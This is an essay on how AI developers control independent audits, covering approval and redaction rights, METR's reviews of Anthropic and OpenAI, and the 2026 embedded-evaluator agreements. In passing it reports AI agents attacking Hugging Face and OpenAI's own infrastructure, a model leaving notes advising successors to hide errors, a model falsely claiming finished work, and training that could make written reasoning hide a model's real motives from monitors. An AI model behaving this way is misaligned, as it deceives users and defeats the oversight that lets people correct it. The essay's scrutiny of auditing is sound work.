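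The greater difficulty is how broad the categories should be. Internal incidents and safeguards are sensitive, but they are also what people most want an auditor to examine. If the list protects everything non-public about them, it amounts to an approval right. A workable list would protect the details that help an attacker or a competitor, and leave the auditor free to say that an incident occurred, how serious it was and whether the safeguards worked.

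The list also changes how doubtful passages are handled. Under general approval, one such passage can hold up the entire report until the developer is satisfied. With a list, the developer has to name the passage and the category, so a third person can check whether the objection is justified. Bucknall and colleagues propose a neutral intermediary who can see both sides' information, and who could also settle these disputes. Bucknall and colleagues expect resistance to the proposal because developers would have to give up some control over evaluations. The developer should be consulted because it knows more, but it should not decide alone, because an unfavourable report hurts it.

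### Would developers stop inviting auditors?

Bucknall and colleagues say that evaluators have "minimal bargaining power", because a developer that dislikes their terms can walk away without consequences. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments that give them access, but that it did not yet have any. METR's *Updates* mentions commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026, so METR is no longer short of money, but donors cannot give it access to unreleased models.

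METR's admission that it held back some criticism to stay on good terms with developers shows that auditors fear exclusion, but not that developers would exclude them. The best evidence of what developers do is the Frontier Risk Report, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined although they could not veto it. Its main conclusion, that agents inside such companies could plausibly start a rogue deployment, is unlikely to have pleased them. METR's list of its work nevertheless includes a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and the attack on OpenAI's monitoring system, published in October. The list includes nothing comparable for Google or Meta, but it omits some of METR's reports.

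It is unclear how far this example generalizes. The four companies kept control over non-public evidence and could leave the project quietly. They may also have trusted METR because of its past restraint, and might refuse a newcomer the same terms. The example is reasonable evidence that a well-regarded auditor can gain deep access without giving the developer a veto, but it is unknown whether developers would also give up redaction.

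Suppose, though, that developers would admit fewer auditors without the right to approve reports. What the public learned from the remaining audits would still matter. Imagine that half of 100 audits find a serious fault, and developers approve all 50 favourable reports but only 10 of the others. Readers see 60 reports, and five in six are favourable, which makes the models look much safer than they are. If developers instead lose their approval right and cancel 40 of the audits at random, readers again see 60 reports, but about half are unfavourable, the same share as in the original 100 audits.

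The public is better informed in the second case, but the developers cannot repair the 20 faults that the cancelled audits would have uncovered. A developer that suspects a fault also has more reason to cancel. The threat of fewer invitations is therefore a strong argument if audits exist mainly to help developers improve their models, but a much weaker one if they exist to inform the public.

### Three hard cases

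Suppose an auditor discovers that a model on sale gives workable help with making a dangerous pathogen if the user asks a certain series of questions. The evidence is a transcript that nobody should publish. Even the conclusion alone could do harm, because malicious people would learn which model to try before the developer fixes the problem. The auditor should not be free to publish either on its own judgement. This case supports a permanent approval right over the transcript, and an approval right over the conclusion until the problem is fixed.

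But that right needs limits. Without a deadline, the developer could keep the conclusion secret by never repairing the fault. Computer security has a similar practice called coordinated disclosure, in which researchers first report a weakness privately so that the manufacturer can repair it. Hurel and colleagues want to formalise this for AI evaluations. Approval also need not come from the developer. A government institute with biological expertise could judge the danger at least as well, and would have less to lose from publication.

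A secret training method poses a different problem. Suppose a developer cuts its costs by rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks convincing. Competitors would like to know how. The method might also teach the model to omit the real reasons for its actions from that reasoning, which would make any monitor that reads it less reliable. The auditor can report that the training influences the written reasoning, and that the auditor therefore trusts the monitor less, without giving competitors more than a hint of the method.

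Sometimes even this general statement would reveal the secret. The auditor could then remove it, tell readers that it removed something important, and still publish its conclusion about the monitor. Redaction is justified because it prevents most of the harm, which is one company's loss of a commercial advantage. An approval right would let the developer suppress the warning as well as the method.

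Finally, suppose that an auditor tests a public model on its own tasks and finds that the model falsely claims to have finished the work in one case out of ten. The report contains no trade secret, usable attack or dangerous knowledge, so there is nothing to redact. The developer can only object that it would not have invited the auditor had it expected this result. That complaint is legitimate, because a company that allows an audit may look worse than a competitor that refuses one, but requiring all developers to undergo audits would largely remove the disadvantage. The developer can also publish a reply, and it should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft. None of this justifies letting the developer approve or redact the report, yet the clause OpenAI published would let OpenAI block it as easily as the transcript about the pathogen.

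### What auditors need to keep secret

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the debate has neglected the evaluators' own need for secrecy. They define the conflict using sets. Let Pₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and Rₑ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap (Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual if the owner also requires information that the evaluator wants to hide (Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅).

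The evaluator mainly wants to keep its test questions secret. If they get into a model's training data, the model may remember the answers, and the test no longer measures ability. The developer wants to make sure that the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits, and the easiest way is to monitor what the evaluator types. This is technically simple because most evaluators use the model through the developer's servers. The makers of the reasoning test ARC-AGI were worried enough about leaks that they tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

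Knowing how a test works can be enough to defeat it. Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and air pressure, and adjusted the car's emission controls accordingly. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

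Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store what they type. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether evaluators received it. Some evidently do now, since METR mentions using public models with this setting. But an evaluator may be unable to check whether the developer keeps the promise.

Openness between evaluators and developers also has advantages. After METR's early test of an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could provide much of this help without seeing the tests, by giving evaluators better access to the model and more information about it.

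This secrecy doesn't entitle the developer to approve the auditor's report, because the auditor is the one who needs to protect the questions. But it makes the results harder for everyone else to check. As a remedy, Bucknall and colleagues suggest an accreditation body that would examine evaluators' work and vouch for its quality while the questions stay private.

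## Redactions and whether readers can tell what is missing

A developer that cannot block a report's publication may still be able to remove facts from it, leaving readers to judge the report without knowing what is missing. Since October 2025, several METR reports have described what companies could remove, what they did remove, and what METR could tell readers about the removals. These reports are probably the best public evidence on how redaction works in practice.

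### Four degrees of control

A right to approve the report gives the developer the most control, because the developer can block all of it. If the auditor must also keep the engagement secret, readers never learn that the report existed.

A right of redaction affects only particular passages, and what readers can learn about the gaps depends largely on whether the auditor may mention them. If it may, it can tell readers that something is missing and often how much it matters. In its current assessment of OpenAI, for example, Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi. If the auditor may not disclose redactions, it has to publish the shortened text without marking the gaps. METR and Redwood accepted this condition for the public summary of their review of OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times reported that they could not independently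 disclose any redactions in it. Readers of that summary know that OpenAI had the right to remove passages, but not whether or where it did.

A notice right is the weakest of the four. It lets the developer comment on the draft, but the auditor decides what to publish. Many agreements combine these rights. For readers, hidden redactions can be worse than a veto they know about, because a report with unmarked gaps looks complete and can mislead them.

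### Redaction summary statements

METR addresses this problem with a redaction summary statement at the top of the report. In the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR wrote that, except where it had explicitly noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". According to this statement, METR marked every redaction it considered important to its conclusions, but it may have left others unmarked.

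If there is such a redaction, METR has to issue what it calls a "qualified" statement. Financial auditors similarly qualify their opinion on a company's accounts if they cannot vouch for some part of them. METR might write, for instance, that a company had removed evidence important to METR's conclusion about monitoring, and that the two sides could not agree on how to describe it. Readers would not learn what the evidence was, but they would know that the report left out some of METR's reasons. Two of the METR reports discussed below carry a summary statement, and neither statement is qualified.

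A developer has some reason to avoid a qualified statement, because it appears at the top of the report, where journalists will see it. The threat of one may help the auditor negotiate a short description of the missing passage in the text. METR and OpenAI used this approach in August 2026. They looked for wording both could accept at each redaction, and METR reserved the summary statement for important removals they could not agree on.

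The auditor decides what counts as "important", which METR calls a subjective judgement call. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it had neither marked these removals nor qualified its statement because of them.

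An auditor may honestly call a redaction unimportant even when it removes facts that matter to a reader who wants to check the auditor's conclusion. Suppose an auditor has five internal incidents showing that a company's monitor is unreliable, and the company removes three of them from the report. The auditor has seen all five and would reach the same conclusion from any two. The reader sees only two and could reasonably think the auditor is exaggerating.

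The statement also covers only what the auditor knew about and the developer then removed, not documents the developer never showed the auditor or questions the contract excluded.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published its own assessment of sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR. It had given METR both the unredacted text and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the difference.

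METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judges the redactions by their scope, whether METR agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether any were material to METR's own disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions relatively small. They concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that Anthropic had cut nothing else. METR also agreed with Anthropic's reasons, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information.

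Only one group of redactions was material. Anthropic's argument relied partly on Claude Opus 4 not differing dramatically in ability from the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 or from Opus 4.1, and Anthropic had removed much of the evidence for this. METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise what was missing. The final version states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and some details about Opus 4.1. The estimate itself stayed secret, which METR considered appropriate.

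However, METR could not directly verify the estimate. A reader who accepts this part of the argument has to trust METR's judgement, and METR had to trust Anthropic's figures. Disclosing the redaction lets readers see this dependence but does not remove it.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that it had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. In one answer, Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had spoken to only one by publication.

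Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR wrote that it had not altered its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. METR understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions. It described this understanding as informal, so METR probably could not have enforced it.

METR reviewed a second sabotage report in March 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6. This time the public version had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) checks each reason. Anthropic had attributed four redactions to intellectual property, but METR found that one of these passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought the label should also mention operational security.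 Readers of the public version could not have made these small corrections themselves. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published some information from one of the five passages with little downside, but METR did not say which passage.

The review also leaves out some answers that Anthropic gave METR privately. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the private answers led it to soften or withdraw an objection. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had. Anthropic explained the cause, and METR dropped the point. The review marks it as resolved by private correspondence, so readers know that there is an explanation but not what it is. This is not strictly a redaction, because Anthropic removed nothing from a text, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have made such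 answers public.

Objections can also disappear between drafts. Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's first review, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues. METR published both reviews, so readers can see what it originally criticised (METR, 2026). It also disclosed that it rephrased one minor point during Anthropic's publication review, because the original wording revealed too much about how the company had changed its training.

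Anthropic could veto the entire review, so METR's position was weaker than this openness suggests. Anthropic kept that veto in May, when METR examined the company's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe caused by its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was the harshest of the three. METR agreed with the claim, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and called Anthropic's own evidence inadequate.

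That evidence was mainly a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had written that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the company's threshold, roughly, being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR learned privately that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, and said so in print. Anthropic neither vetoed the review nor redacted any of it. A developer with an approval right may evidently let severe criticism through. But METR had not disputed the main conclusion, so the case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if an auditor called one of its models dangerous. METR said it wanted to limit future publication reviews to redactions.

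### Four companies in one report

In November 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each AI company as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry. The first of these, the Frontier Risk Report, covered an assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR first wrote private reports for the four companies, and the companies then chose which non-public facts could appear in the public report. They could also have a fact anonymised, but their only right over the text was to be notified of it.

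Until a company had approved its first non-public fact for publication, it could also leave the project for any reason without the public learning that it had taken part. This approval came after the private reports, so although a company could not remove a conclusion it disliked, it could apparently read METR's findings about itself and then withdraw.

Four companies stayed, and outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth began the process and left. The redaction summary statement does not settle this, because it refers only to "participating companies". If companies with bad private reports are more likely to leave, the published report will make the industry look better than it is. But companies may not join if they cannot leave quietly. METR said that the four gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than it had in earlier evaluations. METR's main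 conclusion was also unwelcome, so the option to leave did not keep all the bad news out of the report.

An auditor that covers several companies in one report can publish a fact that is true of all of them without revealing much about any one. For example, METR wrote in its summary for donors that none of the companies' most capable models can carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. It based this on information about the models' architecture, which companies normally keep secret. The fact is important for safety because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful only if the model has to write its reasoning out.

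This method works less well where the companies differ. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, but it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A customer or legislator would like to know which company monitors its agents least carefully, but no company needed to redact that information if METR had already decided not to draw attention to it.

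METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot process to provide robust accountability for the companies, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should learn.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face began under more pressure. On 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack ended, OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood examine its agents' records. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August.

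OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they could not check its reason for starting on 26 June. Almost all the material they reviewed dates from the last week of that period. The agreement also limited them to seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations the month before. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test that the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The researchers were not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate.

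OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it gave them a much more complete set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Cotra said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the team's view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that the team had understood some major points only on the last day. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after two days, METR could have published a much less accurate report with the same unqualified statement at the top, because nobody would have redacted anything important from it.

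Other limits on access affected the result. The researchers could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and they had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They spoke at some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The text was far too long for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warned that it could not rule out that the model had misled the team. METR accepted no payment for the work.

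OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, which OpenAI's supplier terms would otherwise forbid. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

Many of the redactions are visible. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than a hundred excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty in the public report, and METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. Readers can also see from notes that OpenAI removed figures on the length of the transcripts, part of one agent's name, and information about how the main model was trained and used.

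Paraphrasing loses important evidence here because one of the seven questions concerned the agents' reasoning, and their exact words are the main evidence of it. METR said it was unsure what parts of some excerpts meant, and a reader who has only METR's paraphrase cannot propose a better interpretation. But the brackets show which quotations are genuine, and thirty genuine quotations are enough to give an impression of how the agents reasoned.

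METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions it had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but those conclusions cover only the seven questions. The missing information about the main model's training might help explain why the incident happened, which METR had agreed not to investigate. An auditor can more easily say truthfully that nothing important is missing when the questions are narrow.

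The statement also doesn't cover changes other than redactions. OpenAI commented on the draft, and in response METR corrected errors and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR admitted that its fear of deterring future invitations had influenced this work. That fear presumably made the text milder, but readers cannot tell by how much.

The critics objected mainly to the scope. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood, told the newspaper that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. His view carries weight because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist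 at the AI Now Institute, rejected the appeal to intellectual property. She said outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about their secrets. Mother Jones called the investigation "not exactly a complete study", citing the short time on site and the reliance on AI agents.

OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers and supported the publication of their report. It called the collaboration an important precedent and promised to use what it had learned to better support future investigations. On the same day it published its own 38-page report, which covers the full two months of the incident in less depth. METR had not seen that report in advance and was not asked to confirm OpenAI's claims. The public therefore has only the company's account of most of the two months.

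These critics object that OpenAI can point to an independent investigation even though it chose the period and the questions needed its approval, but none of them named a wrong finding. METR could have refused the terms, but then OpenAI's report would have been the only one based on internal records. METR improved its access considerably by describing the gaps in its drafts, which suggests that an auditor has some bargaining power once it is working inside a company.

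### What silence tells a reader

Readers can still judge the parts of a report that are not redacted. If a developer uses an approval right to block the whole report, readers know only that the auditor has published nothing, and what they can infer from that depends on how often the developer blocks unfavorable reports. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

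Suppose that, before an audit, a model has a 30% chance of having a serious problem. The auditor finds 80% of serious problems, never raises a false alarm, and publishes only after finding something. Out of 100 such models, 30 have a serious problem, of which the auditor finds 24 and misses 6.

If the auditor can publish every adverse finding, readers hear about 24 models and nothing about the other 76. Six of those 76 have a serious problem, so a reader who hears nothing about a model can lower their estimate of the chance that it has a serious problem from 30% to about 8%.

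Now suppose that developers withhold three quarters of the adverse findings, so readers learn of problems in only 6 of the 100 models. The other 94 include 6 models whose serious problems the audits missed and 18 whose problems developers withheld, so 24 of them, or about 26%, have a serious problem. The audits are as good as before, but the lack of a published finding now lowers the chance that a model has a serious problem only from 30% to 26%.

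More generally, let *p* be the initial chance of a problem, *s* the share of problems that the audit finds and *w* the share of adverse findings that developers withhold. After silence, the chance of a problem is

p × (1 − s(1 − w)) / (1 − p × s(1 − w)).

If developers withhold everything (*w* = 1), the result is *p*, and the public learns nothing from the audit. Readers usually don't know *w*. A reader who thinks developers are equally likely to withhold nothing or three quarters should arrive at about 18%. A developer that never blocks a report therefore loses some of the credit it deserves, because readers cannot distinguish it from one that does. It would benefit from giving up the right to approve reports.

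If the auditor instead announced each audit in advance and planned to report on it whatever the result, readers would see 76 favourable reports, 6 adverse ones and 18 announced audits with no report. Under these assumptions, all 18 models without a report have a serious problem. In reality, a report may be missing for harmless reasons, such as a delay or a dispute over a trade secret, but a missing report would still be a warning sign.

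Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout its March and May 2026 reviews of the company's reports, that the reviews were under way. This made Anthropic's veto less useful, because people would have asked what had happened to a review that never appeared. But when a company quietly leaves an assessment, outsiders can't distinguish it from one that never joined, so they don't know to ask about a missing report.

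## Editorial independence and the embedded evaluators of 2026

A developer can influence an audit by controlling the text of the report, but also by choosing the auditor, paying for the work, setting the questions and deciding which employees the auditor meets. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and publish what they found. Most of the debate since then has been about how many of these powers the companies will keep.

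### Five kinds of control

A developer usually selects the organisation that examines it, and sometimes also approves the individual staff. Payment includes fees, free computing power or free use of models. The scope determines which models, periods and questions the auditor may examine. Interviews matter because employees know things that nobody wrote down, and whoever picks the interviewees can keep the auditor from speaking to someone who disagrees. The fifth kind of control is over the published text.

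An auditor can be independent in one of these respects but not in another. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it took no fee and used its own suite of software tasks. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought, but METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack two months later, OpenAI could only redact the text, but this time it limited the questions and the period.

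Control over the text is probably the most valuable of the five, because an auditor who has it can tell readers about the other restrictions. But it can't replace evidence the auditor never saw, and it can be laborious to use. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post by someone who had just run a months-long assessment of risks at AI companies, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. An evaluator with little time will probably give up on details that seem minor but that another researcher might have found useful.

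### The promises of September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for slower development of the most advanced models and pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees. Reuters quoted him as saying that they should also be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and a few days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

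OpenAI had already published a playbook for third-party evaluations on 28 May. *OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (Ellis, 2026) describes it as a guide to testing systems such as GPT-5.5, which can carry out multi-step tasks and so need more than a simple question-and-answer test. Better testing methods make results more reliable, but they do not determine who may publish them.

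In the September statement, OpenAI said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that assessors should control their findings and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information. These last two principles are hard to reconcile when a finding is itself sensitive. For example, if an evaluator discovers that an unreleased model deceives its users, OpenAI could regard the discovery as the evaluator's finding or as confidential information about the model.

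The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives signed with President Trump at the end of the month, did not resolve this. Independent evaluation is one of the four measures in the one-page Accord, but, as Reuters noted, the text does not explain how the reviews should work. A company could claim to have met the clause even if it chose and paid its own auditor, gave it only one harmless question to examine, and kept the report secret. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and CNBC (2026) reported that he also praised the executives for their "self-policing".

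In a public letter, also from September, evaluators set out stricter minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The first two conditions largely repeat what Amodei and Altman had promised. The third concerns what happens after an unwelcome report, when a developer can fully honor its contract with an evaluator and still decline to offer another.

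Anthropic was the first to name an embedded evaluator. It chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work directly, citing its importance and urgency. It made these decisions while it was still working out what embedded evaluators could see and how they would report their findings, the terms that matter most to readers. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

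### The October negotiations

Two people familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what the evaluators could publish. They said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could carry trade secrets to competitors. Precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second precaution would hamper such a small field. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and a researcher who has just seen how one company monitors its agents is especially well placed to notice what another company's monitoring lacks. Having an observer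 would take less time, but employees might speak less freely in front of a colleague.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports and said evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

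These replies leave much of the original report unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI's denial does not rule out extensive redaction. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for treating newcomers more strictly, since it does not yet know how carefully they handle secrets. But a new firm is the least able to refuse bad terms, and it has to earn Anthropic's trust with reports that Anthropic can block. Anthropic made a similar distinction in October, when it described three tiers of evaluators.

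### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It offered them things such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, which it called "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

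The terms differ considerably. The table draws on Apollo's and Transluce's announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions of the four projects, which thezvi quotes at length.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
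| **Length** | Four months, with six staff | Pilot; a second assessment is still to be agreed | Six weeks from early December | Pilot |
| **Access** | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code, training data, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | A handful of models, raw chain of thought, selected tests, safety documents | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform |
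| **Staff contact** | Employees approved by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names | No interviews listed | Researchers who can provide context | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| **Publication and redaction** | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information | May publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | One report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Will publish some findings |

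Apollo's project, the most detailed, will examine four claims: that training did not give models a reason to subvert their controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The concern is practical because OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its successors to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

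Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it may not withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's 2025 supplier terms lacked this useful limit. However, most unfavourable facts about an unreleased model are also confidential, so OpenAI could cite confidentiality whatever its real reason. Apollo's best protection is therefore its right to publicly explain its working conditions and their effects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

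METR is to study one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run, but OpenAI narrowed the scope of the study. OpenAI admits in a footnote that METR had proposed more, a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

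Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's own post, gives the fullest account of an agreement. Transluce will study whether OpenAI's tests catch behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Transluce must request any access beyond what the contract provides, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. But Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

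The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. This matters because Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about that model. Suppose OpenAI's tests reliably catch deception in its released models but miss it in the internal one. Transluce could report both results to the committee but publish only the first. Its public report would be accurate but make the tests look better than they are, unless Transluce decided that the restriction had affected its conclusions enough to say so.

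Goodfire's project is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thought it looked much like contract work. It may well improve OpenAI's models the most of any of the projects, but it gives the public the least assurance because there is no commitment to publish a report on a defined question.

### When OpenAI won't confirm a fact

Apollo agreed not to publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

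Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it slowed down their agents. This matters for the third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because nobody was watching for it that week. Apollo asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms it, Apollo can use the information in the report, although OpenAI may still ask to redact confidential details.

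If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records. A week without entries would be good evidence, and Apollo would no longer need to rely on the engineer. But the records might be incomplete for other reasons, or the week might fall outside the agreed period. In either case, Apollo would have to ask for more access.

If that fails too, Apollo has to leave out the engineer's story. It could write that OpenAI declined to attest to information relevant to the third claim, and that Apollo therefore has less confidence in the claim. Readers would learn that the evidence has a problem, but not that it concerns a monitor or how long the monitor was off. They also couldn't tell whether OpenAI declined because the story was false, because it couldn't find out whether the story was true, or because the story was true and embarrassing.

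The rule has a legitimate purpose. Employees misremember, repeat rumours and sometimes describe plans that their team later dropped, and printing such remarks as facts would be unfair to the company and mislead readers. OpenAI also has legal reasons to be careful about formal statements. ITPro reported that California sued the company in the week of the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's lawyers would presumably hesitate to confirm another incident in writing.

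Apollo could instead attribute an unreliable remark to an unnamed employee, state that OpenAI disputes it, and let readers judge. Under the attestation rule, Apollo can't publish a story that OpenAI refuses to confirm, even if Apollo has heard it from five engineers and finds them all credible, unless their agreement counts as establishing it independently.

The rule may also affect what employees are willing to say. OpenAI learns from a request for attestation that someone mentioned the monitor, and since it approves the people Apollo talks to, it could probably guess who. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed weeks earlier, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Employees not on the approved list cannot easily go to Apollo in private either. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it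 won't be enough*, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

### Payment and the next invitation

Much of the public debate has been about who pays the evaluators. METR and Transluce decline the compensation that OpenAI offers its assessors, although Transluce lets OpenAI pay for computing and provide devices and desks. Faculty accepts payment from Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that real third-party evaluation requires independence "financially and otherwise". He said an auditor who writes an unfavourable report has to ask whether clients will stop hiring it.

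AI companies have less financial influence over the leading nonprofits than they used to. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, about a fifth of what donors committed in six months of 2026. It does accept free use of models, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation. Paying for that use would remove a possible conflict of interest, but METR would then be paying the company it was investigating, and would still need that company's permission to see the records.

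METR took no fee for that investigation, but its fear of deterring future invitations still influenced the report. A paid auditor like Faculty has to fear losing a client as well as losing access.

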